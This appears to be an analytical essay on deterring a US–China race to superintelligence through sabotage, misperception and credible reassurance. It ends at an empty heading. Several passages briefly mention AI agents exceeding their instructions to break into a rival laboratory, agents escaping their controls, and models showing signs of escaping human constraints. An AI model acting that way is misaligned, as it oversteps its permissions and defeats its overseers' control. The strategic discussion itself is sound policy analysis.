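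American intelligence soon learned that Soviet forces were secretly fighting in Korea. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes memos from 1951 and 1952 that described a "de facto air war" between United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. But Washington didn't expose the Soviet role, and many of the documents stayed secret for half a century.

Carson calls this tacit collusion in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an earlier article on the same war. The two governments were competing, but neither wanted a wider war. Public knowledge that Soviet and American pilots were killing each other would have strengthened the hawks in both countries. By hiding its role, Moscow also showed Washington that it wanted to keep the war limited. The two governments could come close to common knowledge of the Soviet role while keeping it from their publics.

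Carson tested this explanation on 16 interventions in four wars and found that it accounted for both the outcome and the decision-making in 12. Covert action may also be able to send a message. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo cite President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a sign that leaders have used covert action to convey intentions and pressure adversaries.

Even an implausible denial may reduce the pressure to retaliate. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) reports three survey experiments in which Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships and saw evidence of who was responsible. Those told that the country denied the attack were less eager for escalation than those told that it had claimed responsibility. The denial made some people less certain who was guilty and made the attack seem less damaging to America's reputation. An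 earlier experiment by two other researchers, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and a Russian admission. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns the public, not the officials who would decide how to respond.

### Whether silence could work for AI

Washington and Beijing might treat AI sabotage as Washington and Moscow treated the air war. A laboratory would suffer an unexplained failure, its government would privately understand why, and neither side would discuss it publicly. Leaders could then slow a project without appearing to give in to a foreign threat.

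But silence worked in Korea because the Americans already knew whose pilots they were fighting. If a government can't tell whether a rival corrupted its training run, the two sides have no shared knowledge to keep quiet about. Korea also had conventions that both sides understood, which AI sabotage doesn't have yet. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, notes that a government could call its soldiers "volunteers" to mark an intervention as unofficial.

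Another reviewer, John Schuessler, observes that major powers fight secret wars over interests they can bear to lose. Supporters of MAIM think that superintelligence could determine whether a state survives. A government that believed this would find it much harder to absorb an attack quietly, and its rival would find it harder to keep the attack small.

Sabotage would also be harder to keep secret. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, private intelligence firms and online researchers now expose covert operations more often. The direct victim of AI sabotage would probably be a private company, which might tell its investors or the press. Lonergan (2025) adds in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that companies may have different interests from the governments whose deterrence depends on them.

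A more promising approach would be for the saboteur to stay silent in public but admit the act through a trusted private channel, say which project had provoked it and explain what would make the sabotage stop. Lonergan's comparison with cyberspace lends some support to this, since great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances. The private message would still give the target an admission of guilt, and it might not stay secret, as newspapers reported the Geneva meeting within four months. If only a few officials knew about the message, it would not deter the company executives who approve training runs.

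### How AI could add to the noise

AI may itself make sabotage harder to recognise. Lonergan points out that AI tools could automate the steps of a cyberattack, from gaining access to evading detection. They could also increase the speed and scale of attacks. Criminals could use these tools as well as governments, so a laboratory might face many more intrusions that have nothing to do with a rival state.

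An AI agent that went beyond its instructions and damaged an outside system could cause further confusion. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, officials in Beijing might not believe it was an accident. A government caught sabotaging a rival could also falsely blame an agent that had escaped its controls.

In the earlier example, a trace that appeared after 2 percent of ordinary failures made sabotage 82 percent likely. If criminals and stray agents were so active that the same trace appeared after 20 percent of ordinary failures, the likelihood of sabotage would fall to 31 percent. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, as criminals become more aggressive, governments also draw less suspicion and can attack at less risk.

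AI could also help defenders find and stop intrusions, as Lonergan notes. A well-defended laboratory might therefore filter out much of the noise and still recognise an attack by a skilled government, unless that government had disguised its attack as ordinary crime.

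## Misperception between Washington and Beijing

Officials can also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate intelligence because of what they already believe about the other country. A misperception is a mistaken belief about what a rival can do, what it wants or what it thinks. Deterrence by sabotage is vulnerable to all three kinds of error, since each government must judge whether its rival is seeking superintelligence, how the rival would use it and whether the rival has understood the warnings it has received.

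### Where misperceptions come from

The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), used psychology and diplomatic history to explain why these errors recur. Three of the tendencies he described are especially relevant to AI.

People interpret news to fit what they already believe. Suppose Beijing calls for international limits on AI, and two American officials must judge whether it is secretly racing to superintelligence. Both think there is a 90 percent chance that China would make such a call if it weren't racing, and a 60 percent chance that it would if it were, to hide its project or slow its rival. An official who was 80 percent sure that China was racing should now be 73 percent sure, and one who was 20 percent sure should now be 14 percent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same news, but they still disagree nearly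 as much as before.

Jervis did not consider this irrational. Scientists also keep a well-supported theory when a single experiment contradicts it. The problem arises when a belief changes how someone interprets the evidence. If the suspicious official decides that calls for limits are just what a racing state would make, and swaps the two percentages, the same news raises the official's suspicion from 80 to 86 percent. Four independent signs of restraint of equal strength would have brought it below 50 percent with the original percentages, but with the swapped ones each further sign raises it.

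Officials also see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. They know their own government's quarrels and blunders at first hand but see only the results of the rival's, so a coincidence or a junior official's initiative can look like part of a plan.

A government with no intention of attacking tends to assume that its rival knows this. It then sees the rival's precautions as aggressive, because the rival seems to have nothing to fear.

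These tendencies are much easier to find in people who turned out to be wrong. Jervis observed that those who turned out to be right, such as some British opponents of appeasement in the 1930s, had often been no more open to new evidence. Resistance to new evidence therefore does not prove that a belief is mistaken, and the belief still has to be checked against the facts.

### The Belgrade embassy bombing

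On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 other people. President Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake and apologised. The Chinese government did not accept that it was a mistake, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

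George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress in July that the agency had proposed bombing the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, its only target proposal of the campaign. An officer had the right street address but estimated its position from the numbering of nearby streets, and picked a building a few hundred metres away. Military databases should have exposed the error, but they still listed the Chinese embassy at an address it had left about three years earlier.

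Many Chinese found this absurd. The world's most advanced air force had hit the building precisely, China had opposed the war, and several separate checks would all have had to fail. If three independent checks each miss an error 5 percent of the time, all three will miss it only once in 8,000 cases. But the American checks were not independent, because they relied on databases that shared the same outdated address. If one failed, the others probably would too. An observer who imagines a well-coordinated government will underestimate how often checks fail together.

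American officials knew that they had not meant to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and they were slow to see that they would have to prove it. Beijing received a full explanation only in mid-June, when the senior diplomat Thomas Pickering delivered it in person, and the Chinese government rejected it.

In October 1999 two European newspapers, The Observer and Politiken, reported that NATO had deliberately bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied the report, and no public evidence has confirmed it. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer over the bombing and reprimanded six others. These punishments are more consistent with a mistake than with a deliberate attack, although someone already convinced that the attack was deliberate could dismiss them as staged.

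### The war scare of October 2020

In October 2020, American intelligence reports indicated that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. Milley told the Senate a year later that he called because of these reports, and that his task was to convey his certainty that President Trump did not intend to attack. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write that Milley also promised to call Li beforehand if the United States decided to attack.

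Beijing had some grounds for worry. Trump was days away from an election and blaming China for the pandemic, and American forces were exercising in the South China Sea. In September, American airmen training with armed drones in California had worn a patch showing a drone over a red outline of China. Military units often design their own patches, but an analyst in Beijing could easily have taken this one as a sign of official plans.

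The Americans knew they had no plan to attack, so without the intelligence reports they would have had little reason to reassure China. They needed a correct higher-order belief, about what China believed they intended, before they could correct China's mistake.

The public evidence for China's fear comes from the American side, so the Americans may have misread Beijing. Chinese commanders may only have been preparing for the worst case, or exaggerating their alarm to discourage the exercises. It is also impossible to say how much the call achieved, since the United States wasn't going to attack anyway.

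Milley's message was simple, and he was in a position to know it was true. An American official who wanted to reassure Beijing about superintelligence would have a harder task, because private companies decide what their laboratories attempt and the official might not know their plans.

### What Americans believe about China's aims

Many Americans believe the United States and China are already racing to build superintelligence, or at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans at most cognitive tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the commission had offered little evidence of a Chinese programme to race against.

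The president talks in similar terms. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. The administration's 2025 AI plan was titled *Winning the Race*. These statements don't specify what the race is for. A race to sell the most AI services is a commercial contest in which many countries can do well, whereas a race to superintelligence might have only one winner.

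American officials have made this ambiguity worse by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" when it announced new limits on access to AI chips (BIS 2026). *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, repeated the phrase without explaining it. The literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, is also the usual Chinese term for AI far beyond human ability. A reader in Beijing could therefore conclude that Washington claims to lead in superintelligence and is denying it to China. If Washington later wanted to draw a red line at superintelligence, it would have to explain that the term no longer covered ordinary AI chips.

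Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there before the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat.

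Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. A company that profits from talk of a race would encourage it whether or not China was racing. This is a good reason to discount what the companies say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

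### The best case that China is racing

Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses humans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or more than $50 billion, on computing infrastructure over three years.

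The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo to develop AI through the 新型举国体制, or "new whole-nation system", a term for concentrating national resources on strategic technologies. An American who already believes in an AI race will take that phrase as evidence of one. But in the same speech Xi called for an emphasis on applications (突出应用导向), which suggests using AI in places like factories and hospitals more than racing to build superintelligence.

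China's behaviour is also hard to interpret because it has so few advanced chips. It is making its models more efficient, developing its own chips and applying AI throughout the economy. A government that wanted only the economic benefits of AI would do these things, and one that wanted superintelligence but lacked the computing power to pursue it probably would too. The difference might become visible only if China obtained many more chips.

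A state that was racing might well hide it, given the threat of sabotage, so public statements can't settle whether China is racing. Suppose an observer starts at 50 percent and uses the percentages from the earlier example, in which China's calm public tone is 90 percent likely if it isn't racing and 60 percent likely if it is. The calm tone lowers the observer's probability of a race only to 40 percent.

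Secrecy can itself leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. A Chinese crash programme might leave similar traces if leading researchers stopped publishing, companies stopped releasing their best models and one organisation took a large share of the country's chips. Chinese companies still release many strong models openly, which is evidence against a secret national effort but doesn't rule out a small one.

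Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants to lead in AI and that some Chinese companies want superintelligence, but there is no clear sign of a state programme to reach it first. Americans who speak of an AI race with China are right about chips and commercial AI, but they have much less evidence that Beijing has decided to race to superintelligence. It might still decide to do so, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could persuade it to.

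### What Chinese observers believe about American aims

Chinese military researchers have tended to treat American companies as part of the American state. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, had no military use, and its developer, Google DeepMind, was a London laboratory owned by an American company. Yet a 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, found that in responding to AlphaGo these researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to American state power and saw private firms' abilities as an extension of the state's.

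The researchers may have been thinking of their own country, where technology companies have close ties to the state, but they were partly right about the United States. Patell and Guest point out that the American government can buy what it doesn't build. The Pentagon has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and companies and government may draw closer as AI becomes more powerful. A Chinese analyst can reasonably assume that a laboratory's abilities would be available to Washington in a war, but would probably be mistaken to treat the laboratory's research plans as Washington's.

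Mistaking a company's project for a government one affects deterrence. If an American company began to fully automate its research, Beijing might assume that the president had ordered it and send its warning to the White House. Officials there might be learning of the project for the first time, and Beijing could take their confused reply for a lie.

Chinese officials describe American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. After the new limits of November 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua. Their description is partly accurate. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage of the rule that openly aims to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from using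 American chips to "train advanced SI models". In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

American policy has been much less consistent than a plan to contain China would require. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in a single quarter of 2026 Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion worth of data-centre products from its Hopper line, which includes the H200. Yet an expert interviewed for the article, Huo Jianguo, the former head of a trade research academy, said that Washington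 had always wanted tighter controls: "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

Huo's account fits any evidence, because tighter controls can be read as confirming that Washington wants to hold China back, and looser ones as a pause before the next tightening. It may still be right, since Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China a few days earlier. But someone who accepts it would find it almost impossible to recognise a real change in American policy.

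Global Times and the ministries also choose their words for an audience, so their statements may differ from what Chinese leaders believe. The military papers that Xiao studied are better evidence in this respect because specialists wrote them mainly for one another, but they may not reflect the leaders' views either.

A November 2026 essay in Qiushi (求是), the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, shows more directly how seriously the Party takes advanced AI. It warned that the most capable models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

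The Qiushi essay weakens the idea that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, one of the main reasons for Americans to doubt a Chinese threat of sabotage. But an American who believes in the race could take the essay as proof that Beijing understands the value of superintelligence and must be pursuing it, or as an attempt to persuade the leading country to slow down. Qiushi is written largely for Party officials, and an essay meant only to influence Americans would more naturally have appeared in an English-language outlet. The essay does not show whether Beijing would respond to the danger with restraint, sabotage or a race of its own.

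### The chip restrictions before the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, Washington further restricted Chinese companies' access to AI chips. Under the new rule, overseas datacentres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China must get American licences within 90 days or face further restrictions. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although American companies with datacentres there are exempt.

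The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. The meeting was nonetheless very friendly. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and Trump told him that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes their relationship as a fragile rapprochement. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi had urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI the day before the meeting.

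An analyst in Beijing could interpret the restrictions in at least four ways.

The restrictions on China's access to AI chips may have been leverage for the summit. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, says that Trump often makes technology threats or imposes penalties on Beijing before such meetings. He could then have offered to relax the restrictions in return for something else.

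The rule may have been a response to a domestic scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. On this reading, the rule was meant mainly to show Congress that the administration was acting, and hardly at all as a signal to Beijing.

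BIS says the rule closes a loophole. Washington already banned the sale of the best US chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia or Thailand. The licence requirement does not cover systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat to national security.

Many in Beijing see the rule as part of a long campaign to hold China back. The experts in Global Times argued that Washington had wanted tighter controls well before Huang resigned and was using the scandal as a pretext. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry also said the restrictions departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

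Some of these readings are compatible, because a rule's contents and its timing can have different reasons. Johnson says the rule is 132 pages long, and officials are unlikely to have written all of it in the four days after Huang resigned. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from another law firm, calls the rule "long-awaited". So the Chinese experts are probably right that Washington wanted such controls before the scandal, though the scandal may still explain why it issued them that week.

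The administration was also openly divided. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. Asked about the dispute, Trump said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other wants "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had also promised in early 2025 to replace an older rule on chip exports but did not act until November 2026, while billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached datacentres that Chinese AI companies used. A government carrying out a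 careful plan of containment would not have waited so long.

The timing may have been partly a coincidence. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. If Washington issued ten important technology measures a year on random dates, the chance that at least one would fall in the week before one of those meetings would be about 45 percent. The dates are not really random, given Trump's habits, but an analyst who assumes that Washington does everything on purpose will not consider coincidence.

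### What would tell the readings apart

The four readings lead to different expectations about what Washington will do next.

| Reading | What it explains best | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage for the summit | The date | Evidence that Trump offered Xi a relaxation in return for a concession |
| Response to the scandal | The haste and the public quarrel between agencies | Weaker enforcement once Congress turns to other matters |
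| Closing a loophole | The focus on rented chips, and the exemptions | Licences for customers who pose little security risk |
| Holding China back | The long preparation and the earlier controls | Refusals even for harmless uses, and new controls whatever China offers |

The evidence from the summit counts slightly against the leverage reading. Stan cites American officials who said beforehand that Trump would not raise Nvidia and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement. The restrictions also took effect on schedule. But a private offer remains possible, and the 90 days allowed for licences leave time for a bargain.

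A later offer to trade away a measure would be weaker evidence that it was meant as a bargaining chip, because governments sometimes trade away measures they introduced for other reasons. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Beijing responded in October with sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After Trump and Xi met at the end of the month, both sides suspended their new export controls for a year. The deal did not show that Washington had introduced its rule as a bargaining chip.

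Beijing's response to the November restrictions was also ambiguous. The Chinese-language service of Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, carried statements from two ministries on the same day. The Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" (必要措施), while the Commerce Ministry threatened "countermeasures" (反制措施) if Washington insisted on going its own way. An American who sees China as highly coordinated might take the difference for a graded warning, though each ministry may have just used its standard phrases. Washington had already issued the rule, and the Commerce Ministry didn't explain what would count as insisting. American officials were preparing for some kind of response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), but the statements gave them little idea of when it would come or what would prevent it.

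The licence decisions should be the best evidence of what Washington wants. Officials will review applications case by case, and the 90 days run out in mid-February 2027, about five weeks after the current trade truce expires. If Washington lets Chinese hospitals and carmakers keep renting chips but cuts off laboratories that train the most advanced models, that would point to a limited aim. If it refuses nearly everyone, Beijing's charge of containment would look much stronger. Washington may not publish its decisions, but Chinese companies will know whether their overseas suppliers can still serve them, and can tell their government. Someone who shares Huo's view could still dismiss generous licensing as another temporary easing.

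## Mistrust and the difficulty of credible reassurance

Two governments that understand each other's policies may still race, because each fears what the other would do if it held back. A threat of sabotage can't remove this fear, so deterrence also needs reassurance, a convincing promise not to exploit the other side's restraint.

### The security dilemma and trust

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. If Washington protects its largest datacentres against sabotage, Beijing loses a way to stop an American bid for superintelligence, and may suspect that Washington is preparing one. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

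In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how mistrust between states arises and how they can overcome it. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and he defines trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy. How much trust a state needs before it will cooperate depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

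Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, a joint race 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Both countries would then rather hold back together than race alone. Let t be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4t, and racing is worth 3t + (1 − t). Restraint is the better choice when

4t > 1 + 2t,

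which means that t must exceed 50 percent. At 40 percent, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so a country that wants joint restraint more than anything else will race. Its rival may then take the race as proof of bad intentions.

Kydd argues that a state can build trust through concessions that an untrustworthy state would be afraid to make. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

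The United States and China may not face a problem of trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that weigh the benefit of winning against the harm both would suffer if control of superintelligence were lost. If they think that harm would be great enough, they are in a "Trust" world like Kydd's, where both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone. If they think it would be smaller, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are almost level. In a third case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it, which is what many Americans fear China would do. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a joint pause are limited now but improving as people take the danger more seriously.

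### How a few determined racers can frighten everyone else

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, shows how little it can take to destroy trust between governments. In their model, each of two governments knows how much it wants new weapons but not how much the other does. Each would almost certainly prefer that neither side armed, but there is a small chance that it would arm whatever its rival did. Under some conditions, that small chance leads both governments to arm, whatever their preferences.

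The invented numbers below show how the fear spreads. Governments are grouped by how tempting they find racing alone, and those that find it more tempting need more confidence in their rival before they will hold back. Each government knows what share of governments fall into each group but not which group its rival belongs to.

| Share of governments | Confidence needed to hold back | Highest confidence possible |
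|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always race | – |
| 10% | 96% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% | 85% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% |
| 35% | 50% | 35% |

Because 5 percent of governments always race, nobody can be more than 95 percent sure that a rival will hold back. The second group needs more confidence than that, so its members race too. Now 15 percent race, which is too many for the third group, and so on down the table. The last group has the payoffs of the earlier example and needs only 50 percent confidence, but by then 65 percent of governments are racing. Every government ends up racing, although 95 percent would have preferred joint restraint.

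Baliga and Sjöström also found that if determined racers are rare enough, a costless exchange of messages beforehand can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. Such cheap talk achieves more in their model than in Fearon's because most governments in it want the same outcome.

Talk can still mislead, because even a determined racer gains if its rival holds back and so has reason to sound peaceful. But the governments in the middle, which are tempted to race but would rather do whatever the rival does, care most about learning the rival's intentions and are willing to send a tougher message to find out. Once they have identified themselves this way, more peaceful governments no longer need to worry that a friendly message came from one of them, and the fear stops spreading. Official talks could therefore be useful even without binding promises, but only if each side already thought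 the other was very unlikely to be a determined racer. Many of the Americans who describe China as racing to superintelligence don't believe this about China.

### Promises that a stronger state could break

Better information would solve the problems described so far. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why states may fight even when they know everything about each other. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to treat the other well afterwards, so the other may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

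Suppose two states have $100 a year to divide for ten years. A war costs each of them $20, and the winner takes all the remaining money. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting now is worth $480 to each. After the first year, one of them will have superintelligence, and the other's chance of winning will fall to 5 percent. Fighting would then be worth only $25 to the weaker state, so the stronger one would never need to offer it more than that. Even if the weaker state received all of the first year's $100, it could count on only $125 in total, so it does better to attack now.

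A promise to split the money evenly every year would leave both states better off than a war. But the stronger state would gain by breaking it, and both know this. A government that everyone knows is benign has a similar problem, because it can't guarantee how its successors will behave.

### Two obstacles to American restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call such a use of AI "trampling". They want to avert a preventive attack on the United States, so they see reassurance as serving American interests.

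They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that how Washington acts today may reveal little about how it would act with far more power. A penalty that looks enormous now might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters elect new presidents, and people who gain power may come to want more of it. Patell and Guest show that a rival will refrain from a preventive attack only if

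p ≤ c / V,

where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and V is the cost to it of being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as a preventive war, p can be no higher than 10 percent. Three presidential elections that each carried a 5 percent risk of producing an aggressive government would together bring p to about 14 percent. Beijing might then attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

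### Why an aggressive state can afford to look restrained

Sunk costs can make a threat convincing because a resolute government will spend more than a bluffing one, but an aggressive government is willing to spend more on reassurance than a peaceful one.

Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 30 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 10 for a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 40, because the gesture would spare it the war and let it dominate later. The aggressive government will therefore make any sacrifice that the restrained one would. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two for the same reason, since the government incurs them however it later behaves. Gorbachev's withdrawals were more convincing because they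 were not only a sacrifice but also reduced the Soviet army's ability to attack.

Tying hands is more promising, because the government incurs a penalty only if it breaks its word. But the penalty must be at least as large as the whole gain from domination, which is 30 in this example. Both kinds of government then keep the promise, and Beijing doesn't need to know which kind it faces.

Getting restrained and aggressive governments to reveal which kind they are is harder still. The penalty would have to be at least 40, and an aggressive government would have to fear leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because China might catch up, at least as much as it feared a war. Otherwise, it would make the same promise as a restrained government.

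Patell and Guest doubt that political penalties alone could be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need those countries. Some penalty would remain, since even a dominant country might prefer being admired to being feared.

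Congress could raise the penalty by taking more control over decisions to use force, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over within hours, so the bill's wording might not have covered it.

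### Escrow and removing the option

The United States could make the penalty more tangible by handing valuable assets to a third party, which would keep them if Washington broke its promise. Patell and Guest call this escrow. It doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments keeping their leverage, but it raises three difficulties.

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then. Washington could instead keep many AI chips abroad indefinitely, in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. This arrangement would fit badly with current American export controls.

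The size of the deposit is also hard to set. One large enough to deter an aggressive superpower would be very hard to get through Congress, and AI-driven growth might make even a huge sum seem small. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Finally, the United States might use its new power to take the assets back. If the host could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, Washington would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

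More ambitious measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make trampling impossible. American developers might build AI systems that couldn't or wouldn't design weapons for a first strike. Engineers might also build weapons that worked only after an enemy attack, or that switched off when they entered another country's territory. The territorial limit would be easier to make reliable, because a weapon can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

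Nobody can yet make AI systems reliably refuse weapons work, and ordinary scientific work by AI might produce dangerous weapons anyway. A system that kept to such limits might also help build a successor that didn't. Beijing would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, which is much harder to establish than how one known model behaves.

### An uncertain rival is easier to reassure

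All of this assumes that Beijing is sure the United States will gain overwhelming power and will want to abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain, and that this makes reassurance considerably easier. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would abuse one against China. They may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would need to hold only until China caught up.

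Suppose Beijing thinks each of the three steps is 50 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance of being trampled is then 12.5 percent, slightly above the 10 percent limit in the earlier example. To reach that limit, Washington needs only to reduce Beijing's estimate of the third step, which concerns US intentions, from 50 percent to 40. If Beijing were certain of the first two steps, Washington would have to reduce that estimate to 10 percent. Modest measures that would fail in that case might therefore be enough when Beijing is unsure of the earlier steps.

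Washington has a strong reason to start reassuring China early, because Chinese leaders' doubts that AI could give a decisive advantage may fade if the technology keeps improving quickly. Washington would then have to do more to reassure them. Some reassuring gestures could even speed up this change. Patell and Guest suggest stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes, but warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might give the impression that such weapons were on the way.

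Hendrycks and Khoja are far more pessimistic: "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They expect, for example, that an American promise to use ASI peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately building trust, though they agree that it would be very hard to make a promise credible to a rival that was sure of the danger.

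Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would rely less on promises because each could see and disable the other's project. Beijing would probably trust its own ability to sabotage an American project more than it would trust an American promise. But even MAIM requires states to have some trust that they will be left alone if they stop at the red line.

Reassurance could also weaken China's threat of sabotage, which is credible largely because China has reason to fear American superintelligence. If Washington convinced Beijing that it would never abuse such power, Beijing would have less reason to risk war by attacking American datacentres. It would still have some reason, since an AI that escaped American control would endanger China whatever Washington intended.

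### The announcements of 30 November 2026

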